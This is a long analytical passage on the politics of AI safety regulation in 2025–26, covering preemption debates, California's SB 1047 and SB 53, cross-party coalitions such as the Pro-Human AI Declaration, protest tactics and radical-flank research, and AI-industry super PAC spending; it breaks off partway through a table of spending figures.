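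Floor preemption may also remove the reason to trade. A company that has to follow the strictest state's law as well as the federal one gets little of the +10 benefit and still takes the −3 loss. Democrats hold 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto a bill, so they still need support from Republicans, who want something in return.

The positions at a 1 December debate on federal preemption of state AI laws left some room for compromise. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers, head of the CCIA, as saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies want one consistent standard. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and child safety, deepfakes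 and fraud to the states. A federal law strict enough that few states wanted to exceed it might satisfy all three, although companies might then prefer the patchwork of state laws.

### Concessions inside the California bills

In California, safety advocates bargained by weakening their own bill. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and submit to outside audits. After criticism from companies, especially in a letter from Anthropic, Wiener dropped plans for a new state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for lying to it. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek damages before any harm occurred.

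Anthropic moved from asking for changes to saying that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and much of the industry opposed the amended bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener had aimed his concessions at companies, but Newsom had a different objection, that the bill regulated models by their size and cost even when they were used for harmless purposes.

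Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. The bill dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) called it "the AI safety law that Big Tech supported".

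The companies had conceded less than Wiener, since many already published such plans, but the law now required them to continue. It also gave later negotiators a starting point. Ball's draft built on the law's transparency rules, and the federal bills of 2026 copied much of the law's approach.

Two other bills from California's 2025–26 session dealt with the audits that SB 53 left out. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, offered developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries their models caused if they chose to have those models certified by a state-approved private body. This exchange requires certifiers who are willing to fail a client. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would register AI auditors with the state and set rules on their conduct. If the legal protection came first and good auditors never followed, the public would have given up some of its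 right to sue in return for meaningless certifications. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a developer's other duties would have no force unless the developer were liable for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, which suggests that California would be giving up a lot.

### Pledges that invite a match

Rival companies can also make the same concession to each other. When Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, Anthropic committed, without waiting for anyone else, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

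The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar method for the Cold War in 1962. One side announces a small concession, carries it out whether or not the other replies, and invites a response. The concession is small enough that the side making it would not be seriously harmed if it got nothing in return. The following June, President Kennedy said in a speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and by August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The speech may have helped, but negotiators had been working on a ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments.

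Many people will cooperate more if others do. In a 2001 experiment by Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr, 44 Swiss students decided how much to pay into a common fund, given what the rest of their group paid. About half gave more when others gave more. About a third gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave. Even the willing half tended to give slightly less than the others, so such cooperation can shrink with each round.

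Embedded evaluators are a sensible first pledge by this standard. They burden a company far less than a slowdown would, and a rival can find out whether they have arrived, though it will have more trouble learning what they are allowed to see. Letting an evaluator publish bad news without the company's permission is a much bigger concession than having one report privately to its managers, and two companies could both claim to have kept their word while offering very different access. A pledge to slow down would be even harder to check, because training happens in private.

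### Does a smaller second request work?

People who bargain often open with a demand they expect the other side to refuse. In a 1975 experiment, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to take a group of juvenile offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17% agreed. They first asked other students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Psychologists call this the *door-in-the-face* technique. Cialdini thought the students saw the smaller request as a concession and felt they should make one too.

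Each group had only 24 students, so the difference of 33 percentage points has a margin of error of about 25 points. Oliver Genschow and his colleagues found the effect again in a larger replication in Germany, published in 2021. Across studies of the technique, the average effect is small. A 2012 meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and two co-authors found that the technique made people more likely to agree to a request, but not reliably more likely to carry it out.

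The technique works under narrow conditions. In a second experiment, Cialdini's group found no benefit when a different person made the smaller request. Earlier reviews suggest that the technique is weaker when there is a delay between the requests, and that it works better for good causes than for sales. They also found that bigger concessions did not produce more agreement, which is some evidence against the theory that people agree in order to return a favour. Some researchers think people agree because they feel guilty about refusing the first request.

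Organised politics rarely meets these conditions. SB 53 looks like a smaller request after the rejected SB 1047, but the two decisions were a year apart, and the governor's experts wrote a report in between. Company lobbyists also know that opening demands are often inflated, and the boards they answer to won't feel guilty about having refused one.

Cruz's approach to Blackburn was closer to the experiments because the same person made both requests. He reduced his request from ten years to five within days, and she agreed. Unlike the students who agreed to a zoo trip, she then had time to hear from governors, parents' groups and musicians. Cruz blamed "outside interests" for her change of mind, while StateScoop reports that she didn't explain why the deal fell apart.

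## Alliances between groups with different worries

Members of an alliance, unlike the parties to a trade, campaign together for something they all want, often for different reasons. A teachers' union might support limits on chatbots to protect pupils, a church to protect family life, and a safety advocate as a first step towards controlling more dangerous systems.

A senator can ignore a small research group, but will think harder if the group is allied with a union and a network of churches whose members vote in the senator's state. Allies also know different politicians and reach different audiences. Senator Bernie Sanders, who appeals to progressives, and Steve Bannon, whose podcast has Republican listeners, each have little influence over the other's audience.

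Adding groups to an alliance weakens its set of demands, because any ally can refuse to sign. Suppose each of five groups would accept 80% of the proposed demands, and their objections are unrelated. All five would agree on only about 33% of the demands (0.8⁵), and ten such groups would agree on about 11%. Real allies share many opinions, so they would agree on more, but each new member may still remove something. An alliance can avoid this loss by replacing a precise demand with a word that everybody likes.

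### Alliances held together by a vague word

Members of a *conflationary alliance* unite around a word or demand that they understand differently. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term in 2023 in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. Over ten years he had asked about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". He remembers 17 different answers, including the ability to examine one's own thoughts, the feeling of being awake, and a sense of where one's limbs are. Nearly everyone thought consciousness was valuable, and most were surprised to hear what others meant by it. Critch chose the people informally and relied on memory, so this is weak evidence about consciousness, but it shows how people can agree that something is important while meaning different things by the word for it.

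Critch argues that confusion about what a word means makes an alliance around it grow, since each extra meaning brings in more people. Defining the word would split the members up, so they tend to avoid defining it, sometimes deliberately and sometimes out of habit. He lists "safety" among the words in AI debates that might work this way.

The case for these alliances is that people who will never agree on first principles may still need to act together. In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch compares them with the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral or religious beliefs support the same rules for their own reasons. Such a consensus doesn't require anyone to be confused. Critch tries to rely on an ambiguous word only when he is willing to say openly that the people involved may mean different things by it.

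One argument against these alliances is that vague open letters only postpone disagreement, which returns when somebody has to write a bill. Safety advocates also worry that a voter who hears "keep AI under control" and pictures parental controls on a chatbot has learned nothing that would make them support an international halt to AI development. Some safety advocates think only drastic policies would be enough, and that legislators won't pass those unless they understand the danger. This objection is weaker for modest measures such as incident reporting, since legislators can vote for the same reports whether they worry about teenagers' safety, hackers or rogue AI.

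### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel to discuss AI at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter. They didn't know who else was coming until they walked in. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that they included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organisers and commentators from Donald Trump's movement.

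The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, had noticed that companies' views tended to dominate such events because the companies were large and rich. Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed the institute's earlier set of 23 principles, written at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, and both went on to run companies racing to build AI.

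The group's Pro-Human AI Declaration came out on 4 March. It has 33 principles, although AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters including Bannon, Susan Rice, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have now signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who has led Microsoft's work on AI, is among them, so the exclusion of industry did not apply to signing.

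Some of the principles are specific. The signatories want companies to test chatbots for effects on suicidal thoughts before release, label AI-generated content, and face a ban on legal personhood for AI. Others leave the hard decisions for later:

| Principle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control | Whether this means an off-switch, a worker's right to overrule software or a vote in Congress |
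| No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Who measures the agreement, and what happens if another country goes ahead |
| Share the benefits of AI broadly | Taxes, higher wages or public ownership |
| Independent oversight | A federal agency, the states or private auditors |

The ban on superintelligence repeats the demand in the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 letter. Safety advocates therefore kept their most drastic demand in a document that churches and unions signed, which counts against the idea that broad alliances always drop such demands. But according to the institute, the signatories agreed only "with the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a body linked to the largest American union federation, added its own statement. It called for a debate centred on work, stronger bargaining rights and copyright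 protection, and warned against treating the spread of AI as inevitable.

None of the 33 principles mentions copyright, bias, discrimination, surveillance, data centres or China. These omissions may help explain the near-unanimity in New Orleans, where even the least popular position won 94% approval. It may also have helped that attendees had accepted an invitation to a meeting about the harm AI does, and that the organisers had developed the text in several workshops.

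The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports similar enthusiasm among the wider public. Of 1,004 likely voters, 80% preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. Respondents chose between opposing statements, so the result has the same weakness as the forced choices in polls about China.

The most visible joint action was the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. Sanders and Bannon spoke, and other participants included actors, clergy and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. In *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, Curi (2026) reports that both men attacked the industry's power but disagreed about China. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American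 chips and technology before turning to rules at home.

These positions can be compatible. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting exports to it. But the positions lead to different bills, and an alliance must choose which to campaign for. Sanders said he would introduce a ban on superintelligence the following week with Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House. NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had ruled out a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. The House was preparing to vote on an AI bill that week, but that bill concerned electricity costs from data centres.

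The Declaration has made it easier for people on the left and right to appear together. There is less evidence that it has changed the law, since Congress had passed no federal safety rules by early December.

### A conservative alliance for children and families

The Alliance for a Better Future, launched on 23 March 2026, is a narrower coalition of parents, technologists and conservative policy groups that grew out of earlier campaigns for children's safety online. According to its *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), nine organisations have seats on its policy council, including the Heritage Foundation and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The alliance plans to spend at least $10 million this year on campaigns in Washington and the states.

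The alliance presents itself as pro-AI. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, says in *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) that America can make great AI with "American values, not just Silicon Valley values". Its chairman, Tim Estes, says America needs trustworthy AI to win the race with China. A Republican legislator can support this position without opposing the president's wish to stay ahead.

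Its campaigns rely on the stories of individual children. In July it began publishing 250 profiles of children it says were harmed by AI or other algorithm-driven platforms, one for each year since American independence. The first was of Juliana, a 13-year-old who had confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. According to Alliance for a Better Future (2026), the chatbot suggested that she wait until morning instead of waking anyone.

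Its members largely share a moral outlook, so they can ask for more precise protections for children than the New Orleans group could. But they do without the unions and progressives who might persuade Democrats, and their message contains little about losing control of AI. An organisation can belong to both alliances, as the conservative Institute for Family Studies does, and so support a broad statement of principles while still working on detailed bills with groups it trusts.

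Humans First tried to combine left and right inside one organisation. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a meeting of about 75 people in a Manhattan church annex in March. The speakers were an organiser from the climate group Sunrise Movement and Alexander McCoy, who led Humans First's left-wing coalition. Amy Kremer, a founder of Women for Trump, led its conservative coalition. Humans First supported a Florida bill to stop children using companion chatbots without a parent's permission, which some people opposed because it could require age checks. Organisers mentioned the bill only briefly at the Manhattan meeting, according to Spitfire News.

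A month later, Humans First became a purely conservative group under Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original plan was "a great idea" in theory, but that left and right work differently and even use different vocabulary. This suggests that it is easier for the two sides to appear together at a one-day event than to run an organisation together, though one failure doesn't prove that mixed organisations can't last.

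### Arguing from an ally's values

Kremer's point about vocabulary fits research on *moral reframing*, which means arguing for a policy by appealing to the listener's values instead of one's own. Psychologists have found that American liberals tend to judge right and wrong by harm and fairness, while conservatives also care a great deal about loyalty, authority and purity.

When people try to persuade those with different values, they seldom appeal to those values. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2015) asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, while 69% appealed to liberal ones. When conservatives wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language, only 8% appealed to liberal values. In further experiments, conservatives were more supportive of same-sex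 marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness.

Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer (2023) ran two experiments, with 4,138 participants in total, about an invented presidential candidate with a left-wing economic programme. Conservatives and moderates supported him more when he justified the programme by patriotism, family and tradition than when he spoke of equality and social justice.

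Argyle and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their tailored messages did no better than a general one, though the tailoring covered more than moral values. No published experiment appears to have tested moral reframing on rules for advanced AI.

A safety advocate might tell conservatives that no company should be able to endanger American families without their consent, and tell progressives that a few billionaires are gambling with everyone's lives. Both arguments can be sincere, but listeners also have to believe that the speaker shares the value behind the argument, which is a reason to let a conservative make the conservative case.

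Reframing can also change the policy that people ask for. Someone who supports AI regulation out of loyalty to America may reasonably prefer Bannon's chip ban to Sanders's treaty. Safety advocates who need China's cooperation could win over a patriotic audience and then find that it opposes seeking that cooperation.

### The split between safety advocates and AI ethics critics

Safety advocates and AI ethics critics have seldom allied, and some of the reasons are personal. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written with Emily Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the Signal Foundation, criticised him for not having supported Gebru and other colleagues. Hinton told CNN that their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as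 his.

The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The four replied that the letter's signatories were worrying about imaginary future systems while companies exploited workers and concentrated power. In their view, researchers who had ignored their warnings were now using the paper to support a different cause.

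Money adds to the distrust. Much of the funding for AI safety has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through the foundation Open Philanthropy. He is associated with *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In 2017 the foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million. People who campaign against the power of technology billionaires have an obvious reason to be suspicious, and some safety researchers understand why. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Daniel Filan of METR remarked that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong.

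Who gets heard also causes resentment. Prime ministers and company heads discussed extinction at Bletchley Park, while people AI had already hurt had much less access. Transformer notes that the groups least represented in the AI safety field include content moderators in Nairobi, who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour, and women humiliated by fake sexual images.

The two camps also define "safety" differently. Safety advocates usually mean that a system stays under human control and doesn't help anyone build a weapon. An AI ethics critic would call a welfare system unsafe if it wrongly cut off people's payments, even if officials controlled it completely. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ethics critics could reasonably conclude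 that official "safety" work mostly excluded their concerns.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in 2021 that the camps should cooperate anyway. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for agreement on a rule among people who disagree about the reasons for it. Unlike members of a conflationary alliance, the allies would know that they disagreed. Independent tests, incident reports, whistleblower protection and developer liability would be useful against both biased systems and dangerous ones.

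McCoy makes a more political argument. He thinks job losses, surveillance and catastrophic risk all arise because investors and executives can build what they like without answering to the public. The two camps have already cooperated on single measures. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. Both camps also opposed the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws.

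But a remedy for one group's worry can make another's worse. Licensing the most powerful models might make a catastrophe less likely, but it could leave a few approved companies in charge, and many ethics critics want to break up that concentration of power. A critic who thinks superintelligence is a marketing fantasy would also lend the idea credibility by signing a call to ban it. The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms is a weaker reason to stay apart, since experiments on individuals have mostly failed to support it.

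Ethics critics have built broad alliances of their own. Gebru's research institute and consumer, environmental, disability and religious groups have signed a statement on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, has also signed the Pro-Human Declaration. Supporting the same bill may be a more realistic goal for the two camps than forming a joint organisation, because neither would have to forgive the other or accept its definition of safety.

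### The dispute over a mass movement

In September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warned safety advocates against building a popular movement. Leicht argues that a movement needs an unchanging demand, like the one that united people with very different complaints in Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, but useful AI policies change with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be defending an obsolete position, and might treat any change as betrayal.

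Campaigners also can't see whether they are reducing the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the figures to show supporters why they are moving from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht therefore expected more tangible causes, such as jobs, the environment and hostility to big companies, to take over the movement.

Leicht also feared that organising the public would make the support that already exists look fake. Politicians care about 5,000 protesters mainly as a sign of a much larger public mood, and protesters recruited by a foundation are not good evidence of that mood. He thought opponents would accuse even people who had worried about AI all along of *astroturfing*, which means passing off a paid campaign as spontaneous. He preferred small organisations that speak for a particular group. His model was Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned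 against AI-generated images of child abuse.

Transformer replied in April 2026 that the quiet approach had already failed. Safety advocates had spent years talking to officials and executives, and had left lobbyists and populists to shape public opinion. Companies depend on customers, workers and investors, who can press them harder than researchers can. McCoy told the newsletter that Congress would pass AI legislation regardless, and that organised groups of voters would decide what was in it. On this view, safety advocates had little to lose by joining a larger cause, since extinction already came last in the Seismic Foundation's ranking.

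Leicht's prediction about astroturfing has since come true. In March, David Sacks shared an essay claiming that effective altruists had set up Humans First to lure conservatives, and called the group "a censorship power play". His post had more than 21 million views. Curtis (2026) made a similar charge in July in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. The accusation against Humans First had some basis, because the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and lent it money. The center's early funding came from Open Philanthropy. Kremer says Humans First had become independent before she joined and has taken no money from Moskovitz.

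It is less clear how much damage the charge did. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. Days later Trump cancelled a ceremony for an executive order on AI after several technology executives reportedly warned him about it, according to Democracy Now!. The order he signed in June relied on voluntary cooperation. He may have discounted the letter because of the group's origins, but the executives' influence is enough to explain the voluntary approach. Ordinary Republicans don't seem to have been put off, since most still supported government review of new models that summer.

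Leicht's fear that other causes would take over has come only partly true. Data centres moved voters more than any other subject, and the House acted first on electricity bills. But members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which deals with catastrophic risks, and the November revision would make it stricter. Anger about other subjects hasn't pushed frontier safety off the agenda so far, although nobody will know until Congress votes whether the safety clauses survive.

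The growth in public interest since April and the call by company heads for a slowdown in September both support Transformer's argument. NHPR attributes the call partly to concern about data centres and the influence of AI, and partly to warnings from insiders. But the Hugging Face break-in, which organisers did not bring about, also happened between those dates, in July. Humans First had also given up its cross-party model at about the time Transformer quoted McCoy saying one was needed.

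The newsletter probably overstated how easily everyday worries would draw people to protests. McCoy had said that talk of extinction would not bring out hundreds of people but that jobs and surveillance would. In early March, protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to oppose military AI and state surveillance, and Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes "a small throng". Local campaigns against data centres have done far better, perhaps because residents know which building they oppose and which official can block it.

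The evidence so far favours having several organisations, each with its own members, cooperate on particular bills. This is close to Leicht's alternative, and it also involves the ordinary voters Transformer wanted to include. Encode describes its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as "a central figure" behind California's transparency law, SB 53. That is the group's own account, but no mass movement can yet claim credit for a comparable law on frontier AI.

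### Protest and the radical flank

A *radical flank effect* is a change in support for moderate groups caused by more extreme ones. It can be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for what the extremists do. Leicht expects a negative effect in AI safety, because few people know the field well enough to tell its groups apart and because many of the groups share funders.

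PauseAI's demand for a halt is radical, but the group mostly pursues it through lawful protests and lobbying. Stop AI, a smaller group in California, uses civil disobedience, and police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. One of its activists, Guido Reichstadter, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, according to RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026). Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026.

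Disruptive protest tends to reduce support for the group that uses it. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) reported six experiments in *The Activist's Dilemma*, three of them preregistered. Participants read about either moderate or extreme protests by movements such as animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump groups. The extreme protests involved acts such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six experiments, people who read about extreme protests supported the movement less, and in five they also supported its cause less. They identified less with the protesters, even when they shared the protesters' politics. The dilemma is that extreme protests also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

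Moderate groups may still benefit when another group in their movement uses radical tactics. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and a preregistered one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description never changed, and another group in the same movement. The researchers separately varied whether the other group had radical tactics and whether it had a radical agenda. Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group because it seemed less radical by contrast and people identified with it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect.

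If this result also holds in the AI debate, it weakens the common argument that calling for a total halt makes mandatory testing look modest. PauseAI's demand wouldn't help moderate groups much while its methods remain peaceful and orderly. Any benefit would come from tactics like Stop AI's, which would probably reduce support for Stop AI itself.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect outside an experiment. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days, and YouGov surveyed 1,415 British people before and after. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. Support for climate policies did not noticeably change. The study had no control group, because the whole country could follow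 the news, so something else that month might have caused the small rise.

Applying these findings to AI requires caution. Friends of the Earth has been well known in Britain for decades, whereas most Americans probably couldn't name a moderate AI safety group, and people can't compare a radical group with one they have never heard of. More support for an organisation also doesn't mean more support for the laws it wants. Finally, blocking a road is very different from trying to hurt someone, so the findings may not apply to violence.

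Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that he was carrying a manifesto with the names and addresses of other AI executives, had written about existential risk, and had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over the previous two years. Many people on social media cheered the attack, but PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

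Transformer suggests that a broad movement would give angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate campaigning have not led to many attacks on oil executives. One could equally argue that a larger audience for warnings of extinction will include more people who might turn violent. A single attack is too little evidence to show which effect is stronger.

Moderates have good historical reason to distance themselves from violence. The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that counties near non-violent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points towards the Democrats in presidential elections. He estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 points towards the Republicans. Those were mass protests about civil rights, and an attack by one man may have much less effect.

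Nobody appears to have surveyed the same people before and after the attack on Altman's home. Support for regulation was higher in October than the previous December, so the attack did no obvious lasting damage, though support might have risen further without it.

A group can distance itself from a radical more easily if it acts before any violence occurs. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its head of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs, which he later said he regretted. PauseAI had a harder task in April, because it could condemn the suspect but couldn't remove his messages from the news.

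## Campaign money as reward and threat

A super PAC can change how legislators act on AI without changing anyone's views about AI. It helps a few allies win and attacks one or two prominent opponents, which shows other politicians what they could gain or lose. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

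Some groups say openly that they use campaign money as a threat. In 2026 a super PAC funded by renewable energy companies set out to punish Republicans who had voted to repeal most of President Biden's climate law. Holzman reports in *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap* that it put $2 million into defeating Representative Victoria Spartz of Indiana. When she lost, it sent journalists a statement that said, "We want her to know it was us." Its leader was pleased when politicians complained about the group, because he wanted other members of Congress to hear about it.

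### How the threat works

Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill. Let v be the increase in their chance of re-election from voters who like the bill, q the chance that a super PAC attacks them for it, and d the fall in their chance of re-election if it does. Sponsoring the bill helps them at the next election only if:

> v > q × d

If q is 20% and d is 5 percentage points, the threat lowers their chance of re-election by 1 point on average. That is enough to deter them when voters don't care about the issue, because v is then close to zero. The same threat won't deter them if the bill is popular enough to add 2 points.

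A super PAC with limited money can make an attack likely for the few people who lead on an issue, even if it could never afford to attack everyone who votes with them. Nobody can tell exactly how many votes an attack moved, so the super PAC can also earn a fearsome reputation by attacking someone who was going to lose anyway.

### Fairshake's campaign for crypto

The AI groups copied this method from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million in 2024, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. One person familiar with Fairshake's approach said it would help pro-crypto politicians and "tear you apart" if you opposed crypto.

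Fairshake's best-known target was Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Influence Game* (2024) reports that three weeks before the primary, she learned that Fairshake planned to spend roughly $10 million against her, a third of what she had raised for her entire campaign. She had never heard of the group. She finished third, but she might well have lost even without Fairshake's spending, because the front-runner, Adam Schiff, was also running advertisements that raised a Republican rival's profile.

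Fairshake put pressure on politicians rather than trying to make voters like crypto. A former employee of the crypto exchange Coinbase, quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024), said the group had almost no interest in explaining the technology and wanted to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive—reelection". In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law the industry had sought on dollar-linked crypto tokens. President Trump also wanted the law, so Fairshake's contribution is hard to separate from his.

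This method is harder to use on AI because far more voters have an opinion about AI than about crypto. Few people would have rewarded Porter for being attacked by crypto investors, but a candidate attacked by AI investors can advertise that to an electorate in which two-thirds want more regulation. Fairshake also had no rival of similar size, whereas AI money is on both sides. But Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit, about three times as much as its closest imitator in AI.

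### What advertising does to votes

A 2018 analysis by Kalla and Broockman, who also studied deep canvassing, found an average effect of zero across 40 field experiments in general elections. They then ran nine more experiments, which greatly increased the evidence on personal contact with voters, and again found an average effect of zero.

They found exceptions that matter for AI. Campaigning seemed to work better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. It also worked in a few general elections when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Welcoming data centres might now be such a position.

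Most of those experiments tested doorstep visits, phone calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) compared neighbouring counties in different television markets and found that advertising did win some votes, more in congressional races than in presidential ones. Even so, a super PAC should expect its spending to have more effect in a primary, where fewer people vote and many know little about the candidates. It also faces less competition there, because the parties' own super PACs rarely spend heavily in primaries (Axios, *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers*, 2026).

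### The AI super PACs of 2026

Leading the Future, which favours light regulation and a single national standard, began in August 2025. It supports Democrats through an affiliate called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been Fairshake's spokesman. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Leading the Future had $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million tied to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm owns a large stake in OpenAI.

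Public First, which wants stricter rules, started a few months later in response. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group, and it too has a super PAC for each party. Its nonprofit arm has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic gave on the condition that the money go to policy education, not elections. Such a condition may change little, because money for education lets a group spend more of its other money on candidates.

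Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that also favours regulation, launched in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future and similar groups, and it chose fewer races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that it spent over $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, who both lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

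Most advertisements from the two larger networks had little to do with AI. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported in February that Leading the Future had planned from the start to talk about subjects such as the economy and immigration. Its first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned American technology investment but not AI itself, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Other advertisements from the rival networks used a quotation from Trump to praise a Utah Republican and praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. These messages make sense if the aim is to elect members of Congress who will be grateful for the networks' support.

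Leading the Future changed its approach in late summer. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, said it had $50 million and would campaign openly in defence of data centres, according to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026). By then voters were hearing about data centres even when the industry did not raise the subject.

### Why the totals differ

Published figures for AI election spending range from $37 million to over $60 million for one network alone, and they cover different dates, committees and kinds of spending. KIOS's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) covers only congressional races, while HR NEWS (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept that separates primaries from the general election.

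| Amount | Spent by | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $37 million | Both large networks | To about 21 June | Los Angeles Times |
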